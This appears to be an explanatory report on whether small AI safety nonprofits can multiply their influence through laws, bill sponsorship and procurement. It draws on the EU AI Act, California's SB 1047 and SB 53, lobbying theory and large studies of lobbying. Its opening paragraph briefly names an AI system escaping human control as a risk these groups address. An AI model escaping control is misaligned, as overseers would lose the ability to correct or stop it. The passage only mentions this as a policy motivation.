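# Government regulation and procurement as multipliers of small AI safety organizations' influence

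## Small safety organizations, large AI companies and the tools of government

Small AI safety organizations are nonprofits that work to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Their staffs and budgets are tiny compared with those of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and most expensive AI models. Some of these organizations do technical research, and some try to persuade the companies directly. Others work through government, helping to write laws or the conditions that public agencies put into contracts when they buy AI. The companies then have to comply.

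The best-known attempts are in Brussels and Sacramento. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many other firms' products. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a weaker one, SB 53, in September 2025. One could conclude from this history that law lets a small group get around its lack of capital. One could also conclude that the gain from a legal win disappears because the win provokes organized opposition (backlash) or the law is bent toward the companies' interests (capture).

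### The capital-scale objection

The capital-scale objection to small safety organizations is that only those who can spend billions on computing power can affect where AI goes. These companies decide which models exist, what goes into the training, which tests to run and when the public gets access. A nonprofit can devise a better safety test, but it needs a company's permission to try it on an unreleased model, and it cannot make the company act on the result.

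A critic could extend the argument to politics, since companies that can buy computing power can also hire lobbyists, and officials who regulate a new technology need information that the companies hold. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode at 15, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that Encode would build relationships, make what it thought was a compelling case, and still "get clobbered by industry". Some of the opposing lobbyists had been cultivating their contacts for ten or fifteen years. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, said that Leading the Future, a super PAC that generally opposes AI regulation, had $125 million for the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

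The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to a count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the combined 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million. These sums cover lobbying on every kind of digital law, so only part of the money went on AI.

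### How small the organizations are

Comparable figures for the groups are harder to find. Siviq, a website on nonprofit finances, reproduces the US tax return of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying nonprofit in San Francisco that co-sponsored SB 1047. The sources for Encode are a staff count by Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, a later staff list from Encode itself, and a federal lobbying filing with the U.S. Senate (2025). SaferAI, founded in 2023, works on risk management and technical standards; its numbers come from a grant write-up on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. The Future of Life Institute is a larger nonprofit with a policy team in Europe. *About us*, a page on its website about the AI Act, names the staff to contact about the law, and its *Finances* covers the whole organization.

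| Organization | People | Money | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 4 employees (2024) | $2.39 million spent in 2024 | Siviq |
| Encode | 3 full-time (October 2025); 10 listed (2026) | $50,000 of expenses in one federal lobbying filing (July 2025) | Goldman; Encode; U.S. Senate |
| SaferAI | 6 named leaders; the founder then drew no salary | sought a next $300,000, with room for over €2 million | Manifund |
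| Future of Life Institute, AI Act work | 2 named contacts | not stated separately | Future of Life Institute |
| Future of Life Institute, whole | not comparable | $46.2 million spent in 2025 | Future of Life Institute |

California's SB 53 offers a useful minimum for the revenue of a large AI company. Its heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*. OpenAI and Anthropic each have many times that revenue, but even $500 million is about 209 times what the Action Fund spent in 2024.

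The groups had more capacity than their headcounts suggest. The Action Fund had four employees in 2024, but salaries and benefits made up less than a quarter of its spending that year. It also paid $501,237 to outside lobbyists, $476,914 to lawyers and $765,098 in other fees. Its total spending the year before was $139,139. People also carry experience from one group to another. Nathan Calvin, one of Encode's three employees in 2025, had been senior policy counsel at the Action Fund during the 2024 campaign for SB 1047. He was Encode's general counsel by the time SB 53 passed.

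The Future of Life Institute is small only in some respects. Its AI Act website names only two staff members, but in 2025 the Institute gave $26.7 million in grants to other charities and spent $5.0 million on its own personnel and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Lobbying registers also call for caution, because they depend on what organizations declare, and an organization can declare zero despite real activity. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Institute declares zero euros and zero full-time equivalents for lobbying in Germany in 2025, but names three people who do it and describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians. This may be proper under the German rules.

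### The reply: one rule for every covered company

The small organizations argue that they do not need to build anything. A rule applies to every company that meets its definition, including companies that would never have listened to the group that proposed it.

SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual computer calculations. Every large frontier developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess those risks and publish transparency reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Companies can't gain an exemption by raising more capital, and they take on additional duties when they cross the revenue threshold. The nonprofit pays for its staff, its lawyers and perhaps a lobbyist, while each company pays for its own compliance. Advocates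 therefore hope for a high multiplier, the ratio between the change a rule causes in companies and the effort a small group spent to bring it about.

A company that takes an expensive precaution alone may fall behind its rivals, so even executives who favor the precaution have a reason to wait. Regulation that imposes the same duty on all companies at once mostly removes that reason. A nonprofit that instead persuades one company gets only that company's cooperation, which the next chief executive can withdraw.

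Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Silicon Valley overrates what money buys in politics. In her view, political spending works when the public already leans the spender's way or when hardly anyone is paying attention, and AI is fast becoming an issue where neither is true for the industry. Her claim should be treated as a hypothesis, because she runs one of the groups that need it to be true. But the capital-scale objection depends on something like the opposite assumption, that money converts into votes about as reliably as it converts into computing power, which is far from obvious.

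The reply is weaker on enforcement. Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. It would not deter a firm that had decided to ignore the law. If large companies comply anyway, it must be because of their lawyers' habits, the embarrassment of a public violation, or fear of a harsher law next time.

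### The tools

A statute, or law passed by a legislature, can impose duties on companies that never agreed to them. It stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. The AI Act plays this role in the EU, and SB 53 does in California. Statutes tend to state duties broadly. For example, a legislature can require a company to assess catastrophic risks without specifying which tests count as an assessment.

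The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers may follow the Code or demonstrate compliance by another appropriate method, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying duties are compulsory either way and took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them, for example by requesting information or recalling a model, began a year later.

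Codes of practice suit small groups with technical knowledge, because the debate is about methods and a few specialists are enough to make the case. SaferAI took part in the EU process. Its founder, Campos (2025), said in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI had published a risk management framework which the Code had since "largely improved upon". This modest wording leaves open how much of the Code came from SaferAI. Small groups can also gain influence by explaining the rules, which takes few resources. The Institute publishes its overview on its own website about the AI Act, so a company lawyer who looks up the Act there will find a safety organization's summary of it.

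California gives outside organizations an unusual role as bill sponsors. A sponsor proposes a bill, helps draft it and organizes support for it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. (Some legislative databases, and at times Revanur herself, call the legislator the sponsor.) The role has official standing, and the first page of the California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of SB 53 lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action under the heading "source". Revanur says that co-sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 were "in the room for a lot of those negotiations", and that groups in other states usually do not get this access. State senator Scott Wiener, the author of both bills, still made the final choices.

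When a government buys goods or services, which is called procurement, it can set conditions in the contract without passing a new law. For example, an agency might refuse to buy an AI model unless the seller hands over its safety test results. Such a clause applies only to companies that want the sale, and only while the contract lasts. But an agency can write one in weeks, and a company may find it simpler to meet the condition for all its customers than to maintain a separate product for the government. A small safety organization can help by drafting the clause or doing the testing it requires.

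Congress can undo much of this through preemption, by passing a statute that overrides state rules on the same subject, however carefully a sponsor negotiated them. Encode counts the defeat of a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws among its main achievements. States can also preempt local rules. A late amendment to SB 53, which its supporters want to shield from Congress, bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

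### Text, conduct and risk

Claims that a small group "won" often run together three different questions, and the answers can come apart.

Whether the group changed the text depends on what would have happened without its work. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that SB 53 covers internal deployment, a company's own use of its models, including those it never releases, "primarily" because people in the room negotiated hard against companies that wanted it out. But according to the California State Assembly analysis, late amendments took the risk assessments for internally used models out of public view, and companies now send summaries in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The sponsors also lost the requirement for third-party audits. Credit is hard to divide because many people contributed to the law. After the SB 1047 veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose recommendations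 on transparency and whistleblowers became, by Revanur's own account, the core of SB 53. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) presented the law as the end of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and all three sponsors. An advocate's memory of the negotiations is useful evidence about a clause, but drafts, amendments and opponents' recollections are better.

A group can rewrite an entire statute without changing what companies do, if the companies were already doing what it requires. This is a concern for SB 53, because Revanur conceded that many companies were voluntarily producing safety plans before the law obliged them to. Finding an effect requires comparing company conduct before and after the rule, preferably with some evidence that the rule caused the change. Even a law that merely copies existing practice might matter later, because a legal duty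 is harder to drop quietly than a voluntary promise, but that effect would appear only when a company wanted to abandon the practice.

The hardest question by far is whether the changed conduct reduced risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident likely to cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody can count the disasters of that size that a published safety plan prevented, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as a test that revealed a dangerous ability and led a company to delay a release. Revanur herself thinks the "real win" is that California and New York are building offices and expertise that could act quickly if the federal government does not. If she is right, the benefit depends on whether those offices get the staff and money they need and on how they respond to a future emergency.

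## What theories and large studies of lobbying predict

Economists and political scientists were arguing about whether small groups can beat large companies in politics decades before anyone proposed an AI law. Their theories conflict, so supporters and critics of small AI safety organizations can each cite one. Large statistical studies are a better guide, but they mostly record who got what they wanted, and a group can get what it wants without having influenced the outcome.

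### Why companies should usually win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are hard to organize because of what economists call free riding. If a law would help a million people, each of them benefits whether or not they worked for it. The work takes time and money, and one person's share makes almost no difference, so a self-interested person leaves it to others. Olson concluded, in a passage that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes, that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or someone forces or rewards them. According to Econlib's biography of Olson, he thought collective action could succeed if organizers found a way to give people a reason to join.

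A handful of companies can organize much more easily. A company that expects a rule to cost it $50 million has good reason to hire a lobbyist even if its rivals benefit from the lobbying for free.

Olson calls a group "small" when it has few beneficiaries, so a nonprofit with four employees can still represent an enormous group. Lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe benefits nearly everyone, including people who didn't donate, so the free-rider problem is about as severe as it gets. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few and have a lot at stake.

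The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *The Paradox of Group Size*, objected that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. In the United States, very large constituencies such as women and Black Americans have produced much larger movements than small constituencies have. A cause only needs enough contributors, so a few rich donors could pay for an organization the size of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund while everyone else free-rides. Olson's logic therefore allows for safety organizations but suggests that they will depend on a few funders.

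In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can compel people in ways a company cannot, and an industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive of these, because they attract new firms that share the money. By Stigler's figures, US oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Voters put up with this because following every such question would take more effort than it is worth to them. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organize better than consumers.

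Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits, especially where they carried freight over short distances and trucks could compete. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the states, the length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and road quality together explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This supports the idea that economic interests shape rules, but it is weaker evidence that one industry gets its way, because farmers' interests and the public's worry about road damage also fit the pattern.

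A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the argument is easier to defend. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) explains that a rule can improve health or safety and still help large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that their products are safe and effective, and established companies can bear the cost more easily than small innovators.

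An AI rule that required every developer to pay for expensive audits would probably work the same way. SB 53 fits this part of the theory poorly, because its heaviest duties don't apply to smaller competitors. People now associate Stigler's article with the word "capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Whether AI companies have captured AI policy is a separate factual question.

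Stigler also conceded that politics gives outsiders a voice in an industry's affairs that a market would not. He had powerful outsiders in mind, but public hearings are open to weak ones too.

### Lobbying as free labor for allies

Legislators often meet nonprofits that have no money to give and few votes to deliver, which Olson's and Stigler's theories don't fully explain. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain this and other puzzles. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the goal is to buy votes or change minds. The price of a vote also looks implausibly low. One study discussed in the paper estimated that farm groups won votes on a 1985 bill with just $180 in extra campaign contributions.

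Hall and Deardorff argue that a lobbyist works rather like an unpaid member of the legislator's staff. Influencing a policy takes work, and legislators have limited time, staff and information. They care about several issues, some more than others, while a lobbyist specializes in one or two. The lobbyist supplies research, drafting and news about how other legislators will vote. This help lets the legislator do more without changing what the legislator wants.

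In a made-up example of the model, a senator's office has 100 hours of staff effort and always gives 10 percent of its effort to AI. A nonprofit then does AI work that would have taken the staff 10 hours. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours and wants 11 of them to go to AI, so the staff cut their own AI work from 10 hours to 1 and use the other 9 on other bills. The nonprofit's help therefore adds 1 hour of work on AI. The same help would add 6 hours in an office that gives AI 60 percent of its effort, which is why Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to help their strongest allies most.

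The nonprofit can do better by offering help that the office gets only if its own staff also work on the issue, such as drafting an amendment with a staff member. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. If the nonprofit matches each staff hour with an hour of its own, and the staff still put in their 10 hours, AI gets 20 hours of work.

Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that legislators will give access to like-minded public interest groups even when those groups can't help them get reelected, and that the groups' help will make those legislators more active. Citizen groups may have an advantage in research, because the press covers their reports more favorably than those of companies with money at stake. In a paper on trade lobbying, Serlin and You (2026) write that a large body of evidence conflicts with the older picture of lobbying as an exchange of favors. They present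 Hall and Deardorff's theory as the alternative.

California's bill sponsors come close to the model, since they contribute work and the legislator contributes the seat and the vote. This is encouraging for small organizations, but a nonprofit needs an ally to begin with, and free research does little to move a hostile governor. Companies can also help their own allies in the same way, with more staff. Sponsors can't easily claim credit for a bill either, since a legislator who cares enough to make good use of their help might well have introduced a similar one without it.

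### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some companies want regulation, which can benefit a small group campaigning for it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s. He expected companies to oppose the costly ones, but some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. He explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the laws because bars compete with them for customers.

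In an AI version of Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, a safety organization would join with a developer that expects a rule to cost its rivals more than itself. The developer might also believe in the rule. The coalition would have more money than the nonprofit could raise alone, and the laws it helped pass should last longer, because some companies would lose if a legislature repealed them. Yandle thought regulations were hard to reform for roughly this reason.

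The disadvantage is that the partners want different results. Bootleggers need people to keep drinking, which is what Baptists want to stop. A developer could similarly support a reporting rule that burdens its competitors and fight any rule that might delay its own next model. The safety organization would then get credit for a law that companies spend money to comply with but that has little effect on the risk.

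### How one jurisdiction's rule can spread

A rule may also change what companies do in places where it has no legal force. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect because the EU often sets standards for the rest of the world. In her account, the jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and stricter rules than other places have. It must also regulate something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital, and making different versions of the product for different places must be costly. Under these conditions, a company follows the strictest rule everywhere because that is cheaper. Lawyers call this a de facto effect. In a de jure effect, other governments copy the rule, sometimes because companies that already comply with it want their local competitors to do the same.

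Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the law, and thought a de facto effect especially likely for large US technology companies whose products the draft classed as "high-risk". Their forecast came before the final rules on general-purpose models, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of those rules.

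How far an EU duty spreads beyond Europe should depend on how easily a company can confine it there. A developer typically trains one model and sells it in many countries, so if it has to test the model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU, American customers get a tested model too. But it can limit a notice to European users. It can also release a product late in Europe or not release it there at all. A small group working in Brussels would therefore do better to focus its limited time on clauses about training and testing.

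### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) criticizes most accounts of lobbying for relying on famous cases. The team drew a random sample of organizations from US lobbying disclosures, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, some huge and some obscure, which they followed for about four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and grouped everyone who wanted the same result on an issue into a "side", whether or not they worked together, which gave 214 sides in total.

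"Success" here means getting the desired policy outcome. A side scored 2 if it got everything it wanted, 1 if it got part and 0 if it got nothing. Defenders of an existing policy therefore scored 2 if nothing changed, which was the case on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and 58 after four. By the four-year mark, 13 issues had seen modest change and 27 had seen significant change.

The richer side did not reliably win. On the 64 issues where the team could compare lobbying expenditures, the side that spent more won 52 percent of the time. For other kinds of resources, such as campaign contributions and former officials on the payroll, the side with more won between 45 and 56 percent of the time. According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

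This does not mean that a poor group can easily beat a rich one, because the rich were rarely alone on one side. Citizen groups often worked with companies. In a successful campaign for AIDS drug funding, for example, drug companies paid $5,000 each and activist groups paid $500. Environmentalists and car manufacturers together supported a rule that cut the sulfur in gasoline by 90 percent, which oil refineries opposed. That case resembles Yandle's coalition, since the manufacturers might otherwise have had to redesign their engines. When one side looks likely to win, the other also tends to bring in more money and allies. Only 19 issues had a large gap in resources between the sides. Defenders of the existing policy were much richer on seven of those issues, and they kept the policy on six.

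The team also estimated each side's chance of success after two years, holding other factors constant. It measured each side's resources relative to its opponents'.

| Circumstances of the side | Defenders keep the policy | Challengers win some change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorer than most (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Richer than most (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| President's administration does not oppose it | 88% | 24% |
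| President's administration opposes it | 29% | 6% |

Better resources nearly doubled the chance of success for groups challenging existing policy, but from a low base. A rich group of challengers still had a much worse chance than a poor group defending existing policy. The administration's position mattered more than money. After four years, resources no longer had a statistically detectable effect on challengers' success.

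Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons for this. Legislators have little attention to spare, and a bill can die because something else seemed more urgent. Defenders can win by raising doubts about cost and side effects, while challengers have to get through committees, party leaders and two chambers. The officials who control those stages often helped create the existing policy. Challengers also sometimes fight one another, as they did on 22 of the issues, whereas defenders nearly always unite.

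Passing a law therefore changes a small organization's position. Before SB 53, developers were defending a status quo without the duties it imposes. To remove those duties, they now have to persuade a legislature to act. The new position isn't entirely safe, because AI companies and their allies can try to get the duties revoked. The Clinton administration issued broad rules on workplace injuries after the November 2000 election, and Congress revoked them shortly after George W. Bush took office.

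Another reason not to read the study as proof that money hardly matters is that wealthy interests may have won so much in earlier policy fights that existing policy already suits them. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few entrenched groups can have real influence even if total spending on the two sides cancels out. The sample also includes only groups that were present in the first place. The Cato Institute's review of the book notes that money assures a place in Washington politics, while the issues of the poor are missing from the agenda.

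### Seventy proposals in Brussels

The European evidence looks much better for citizen groups. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed Commission officials, who identified 112 disputed issues and placed 1,043 companies, associations and other outside actors on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue. The officials also placed the final outcome and the "reversion point", the policy that would have applied if the proposal had failed (usually the existing policy).

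Their measure of success is the amount by which a decision brought policy closer to what the actor wanted:

success = |actor's position − reversion point| − |actor's position − outcome|

In a dispute over tire noise, tire and car manufacturers wanted no new limit (position 0), which was also the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a strict limit (position 100), and the outcome was at 75. The environmental groups score 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers 0 − 75 = −75.

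Across all the issues, 65 percent of citizen groups gained more than five points and 12 percent lost more than five. Among business actors, 39 percent gained more than five points and 44 percent lost more than five. The average scores depended on the level of conflict and on whether the European Parliament was a full co-legislator.

| Issues | Business | Citizen groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −1.8 | 25.2 |
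| High conflict | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament is a co-legislator | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament has a limited role, usually consultation | 23.6 | 14.1 |

These results are less dramatic than they look, because the scores are relative to having no new law. The typical (median) business position was 27, the typical citizen group position was 100, and the typical outcome was 50. The outcome was closer to the business position, yet the formula gives business 4 points and the citizen group 50. A company that wanted no law at all and weakened one from 90 to 50 would score −50, a loss, even if its lobbying had been very effective.

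Existing policy was less protected than in Washington, because the Commission usually proposes laws that it expects to pass. Of 125 proposals from 2008, 108 had become law by the time of the study and only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn. Citizen groups often wanted the same thing as the Commission and Parliament, so they may have been lucky in their allies. Dür and colleagues say that success does not prove influence. They also study lobbying only from the Commission's proposal onward, so they miss any lobbying that kept an idea from being proposed. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen raise this objection to their own result in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes more cautiously that business is no more influential than other interests.

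### Why neither study settles the question for AI

The most obvious difficulty is group size, since "citizen group" in these studies covers large, long-established organizations as well as tiny ones. Where Dür and colleagues had staff figures, citizen groups employed more people than business associations did, so a victory for a big environmental federation is weak evidence about what three people at Encode can do.

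Both datasets are also old. The American one ends before super PACs existed, and neither covers an industry with as much money as frontier AI developers now have. Baumgartner and colleagues found opposing sides fairly evenly matched on most issues, but this would probably not hold in a fight over AI with most large developers on one side.

The studies also cover different institutions. The American study is about the federal government, while SB 1047 and SB 53 were state bills with official outside sponsors. The European study is about laws, but the Code of Practice came after the AI Act had passed. In the European study, business did better where Parliament had a limited role, which suggests that small groups would find the Code harder to shape than the Act. This is an extrapolation, since the study's sample included no codes of practice.

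A few findings probably apply to small AI safety organizations. Allies in government help more than money does, public conflict hurts companies, and a group close to winning should expect its opponents to spend more.

### A formula for the multiplier

One can estimate the multiplier before a campaign begins by multiplying the chance that the campaign makes the difference by the size of the change:

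multiplier = (increase in the law's chance of passing × extra company spending if it passes) ÷ cost of the campaign

The numbers in this example are invented. A small organization spends $3 million on a campaign that raises a law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The law would make five companies each spend $20 million more a year on safety for four years, or $400 million in total. The expected gain in safety spending is 10 percent of that, or $40 million, so the multiplier is about 13 to 1.

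If the law, once passed, has a 50 percent chance of repeal after one year, it lasts 2.5 years on average instead of four, and the expected gain falls to $25 million. Backlash can do more damage if the campaign also provokes opponents into blocking other bills. If a second law would also have produced $400 million in spending, each percentage point that backlash takes off its chance of passing lowers the expected gain by $4 million.

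| Invented scenario | Expected gain | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law stays in force for four years | $40 million | about 13 to 1 |
| 50% chance of repeal after one year | $25 million | about 8 to 1 |
| Same, and second law loses 5 points | $5 million | under 2 to 1 |
| Same, and second law loses 7 points | −$3 million | negative |

The campaign does more harm than good if the second law's chance of passage falls by more than 6.25 percentage points. Nobody can measure a chance of passage that precisely, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the campaign was worth running. The result also depends on the second law's risk of repeal. If that risk were the same as the first law's, a 5-point loss would leave the multiplier at about 4 to 1.

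Ten percentage points is probably too high an estimate for the effect of one small campaign. In the Washington study, a challenger's chances were 15 points higher when its whole side was at the 80th percentile in resources rather than the 20th.

Spending is also a poor measure of safety. The $20 million could pay for better tests and security, or for lawyers who rewrite existing policies in the language of the law. It could even take good engineers away from more useful safety work. Only extra spending counts, so if each company would have spent $15 million of the $20 million anyway, the 13 to 1 ratio in the simplest scenario falls to about 3 to 1.

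An organization's influence also depends on what would have happened without it. Advocates sometimes credit their own campaign for a law that might have passed anyway, or that another group might have worked to pass. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that another nonprofit would have run an equally good campaign. The organization then added only 2 points to the law's chances instead of 10, and its multiplier falls from about 13 to 1 to under 3 to 1. This correction can go too far, because the other nonprofit was free to spend its time and money on something else, which may have been valuable. Similarly, if three co-sponsors together raised the law's chances by 10 points, they can't each claim all 10.

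A campaign might also only make a law pass sooner. If the law in the example would have passed a year later without the campaign, the campaign's 10 points apply to only one year of extra spending, $100 million, and the multiplier is again about 3 to 1. This could be common, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that better-funded challengers had an advantage after two years but none after four, as one would expect if money often made policy change happen sooner.

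## Case history: the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no rules specifically for general-purpose models. The Council, where national governments vote, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on the draft. Their deal in December 2023 included separate duties for the companies that build these models. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned for such duties since 2021 with a Brussels team of three, against technology companies with far more people and money. Researchers can fairly easily establish what each side asked for, but it is much harder to tell whose requests shaped the final rules.

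### A law about uses

The Commission's draft regulated AI systems according to their "intended purpose", a concept from product safety law. Systems intended for use in areas such as immigration, education or critical infrastructure counted as "high-risk" and had to meet safety requirements, while most others faced few or none. This approach works for software that scores visa applications, but a language model that can write code, translate contracts and hold a conversation has no single intended purpose.

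Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that general-purpose systems already existed when the Commission proposed the Act, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, in June 2020. They attribute the draft's approach to path dependence, because the Commission kept the approach of a policy paper it had published in February 2020. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the draft effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several of its requirements.

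The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) in August 2021, soon after opening its Brussels office. Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, quotes the Institute's warning in *Wired* that leaving general systems out of the Act would "allow increasingly transformative technologies to evade regulatory scrutiny".

The first change to the text instead introduced the term "general purpose AI" in order to exempt such systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, proposed a new Article 52a. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (Open Future, 2021) reproduces the wording, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself "trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. Duties would begin only when someone used the system for a high-risk application.

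### The push to include general-purpose systems

Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, addressed a Parliament hearing by video link on March 21, 2022. He wanted general-purpose systems to meet Article 15, the draft's requirement on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes broad agreement among the other speakers. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI, compared the systems to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when they don't know how customers will use them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it made sense to assess a system at the large company that sells it, rather than at many smaller European firms. Dragoș Tudorache, one of two rapporteurs leading Parliament's work on the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible".

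*General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) set out the Future of Life Institute's position as draft articles. The articles would require providers to meet Article 15 in full and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". Providers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. Before release, an outside body would have to examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

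France, which held the presidency by then, circulated a new text on May 13, 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that the new text deleted Slovenia's article and extended some of the duties for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and a risk management system, to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". The Institute's newsletter reported this under the heading "France backs major FLI position".

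The Institute also worked with a digital rights group. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Uuk of the Institute argued that developers should bear the main responsibility for general-purpose systems.

Companies wanted the French addition removed. Microsoft told the Czech government, which held the next presidency, that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. In September, BSA (2022), a software industry association, and nine others urged the EU to reject the idea and keep the law focused on risky uses. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) reports their argument that the French text would burden open-source developers at every phase of development, even if they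 never put a product on the market.

The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the position kept general-purpose systems in the law but left the Commission to decide their exact duties later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law after it passes. A provider could also avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* treats the postponement as a lobbying success for the companies. That is partly right, but the companies had asked for general-purpose systems to be excluded from the law, and the Council did not agree to that.

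### Parliament after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council's vote. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In March, Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed classifying systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month in the part of 2023 that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* examined. Seven were with the American Chamber of Commerce, and four each were with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

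The group's figures for the whole period show how unequal access was:

| Registered meetings on AI | With industry | With civil society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of Parliament, 2019–2022 | 56% | 13% |
| Members of Parliament, 2023 (277 meetings) | 67% | about 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 (97 meetings) | 87% | 12% |

Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners or their close staff, while all civil society organizations together had twelve. The technology sector's EU lobbying budget had grown 16 percent in two years, from €97 million to €113 million.

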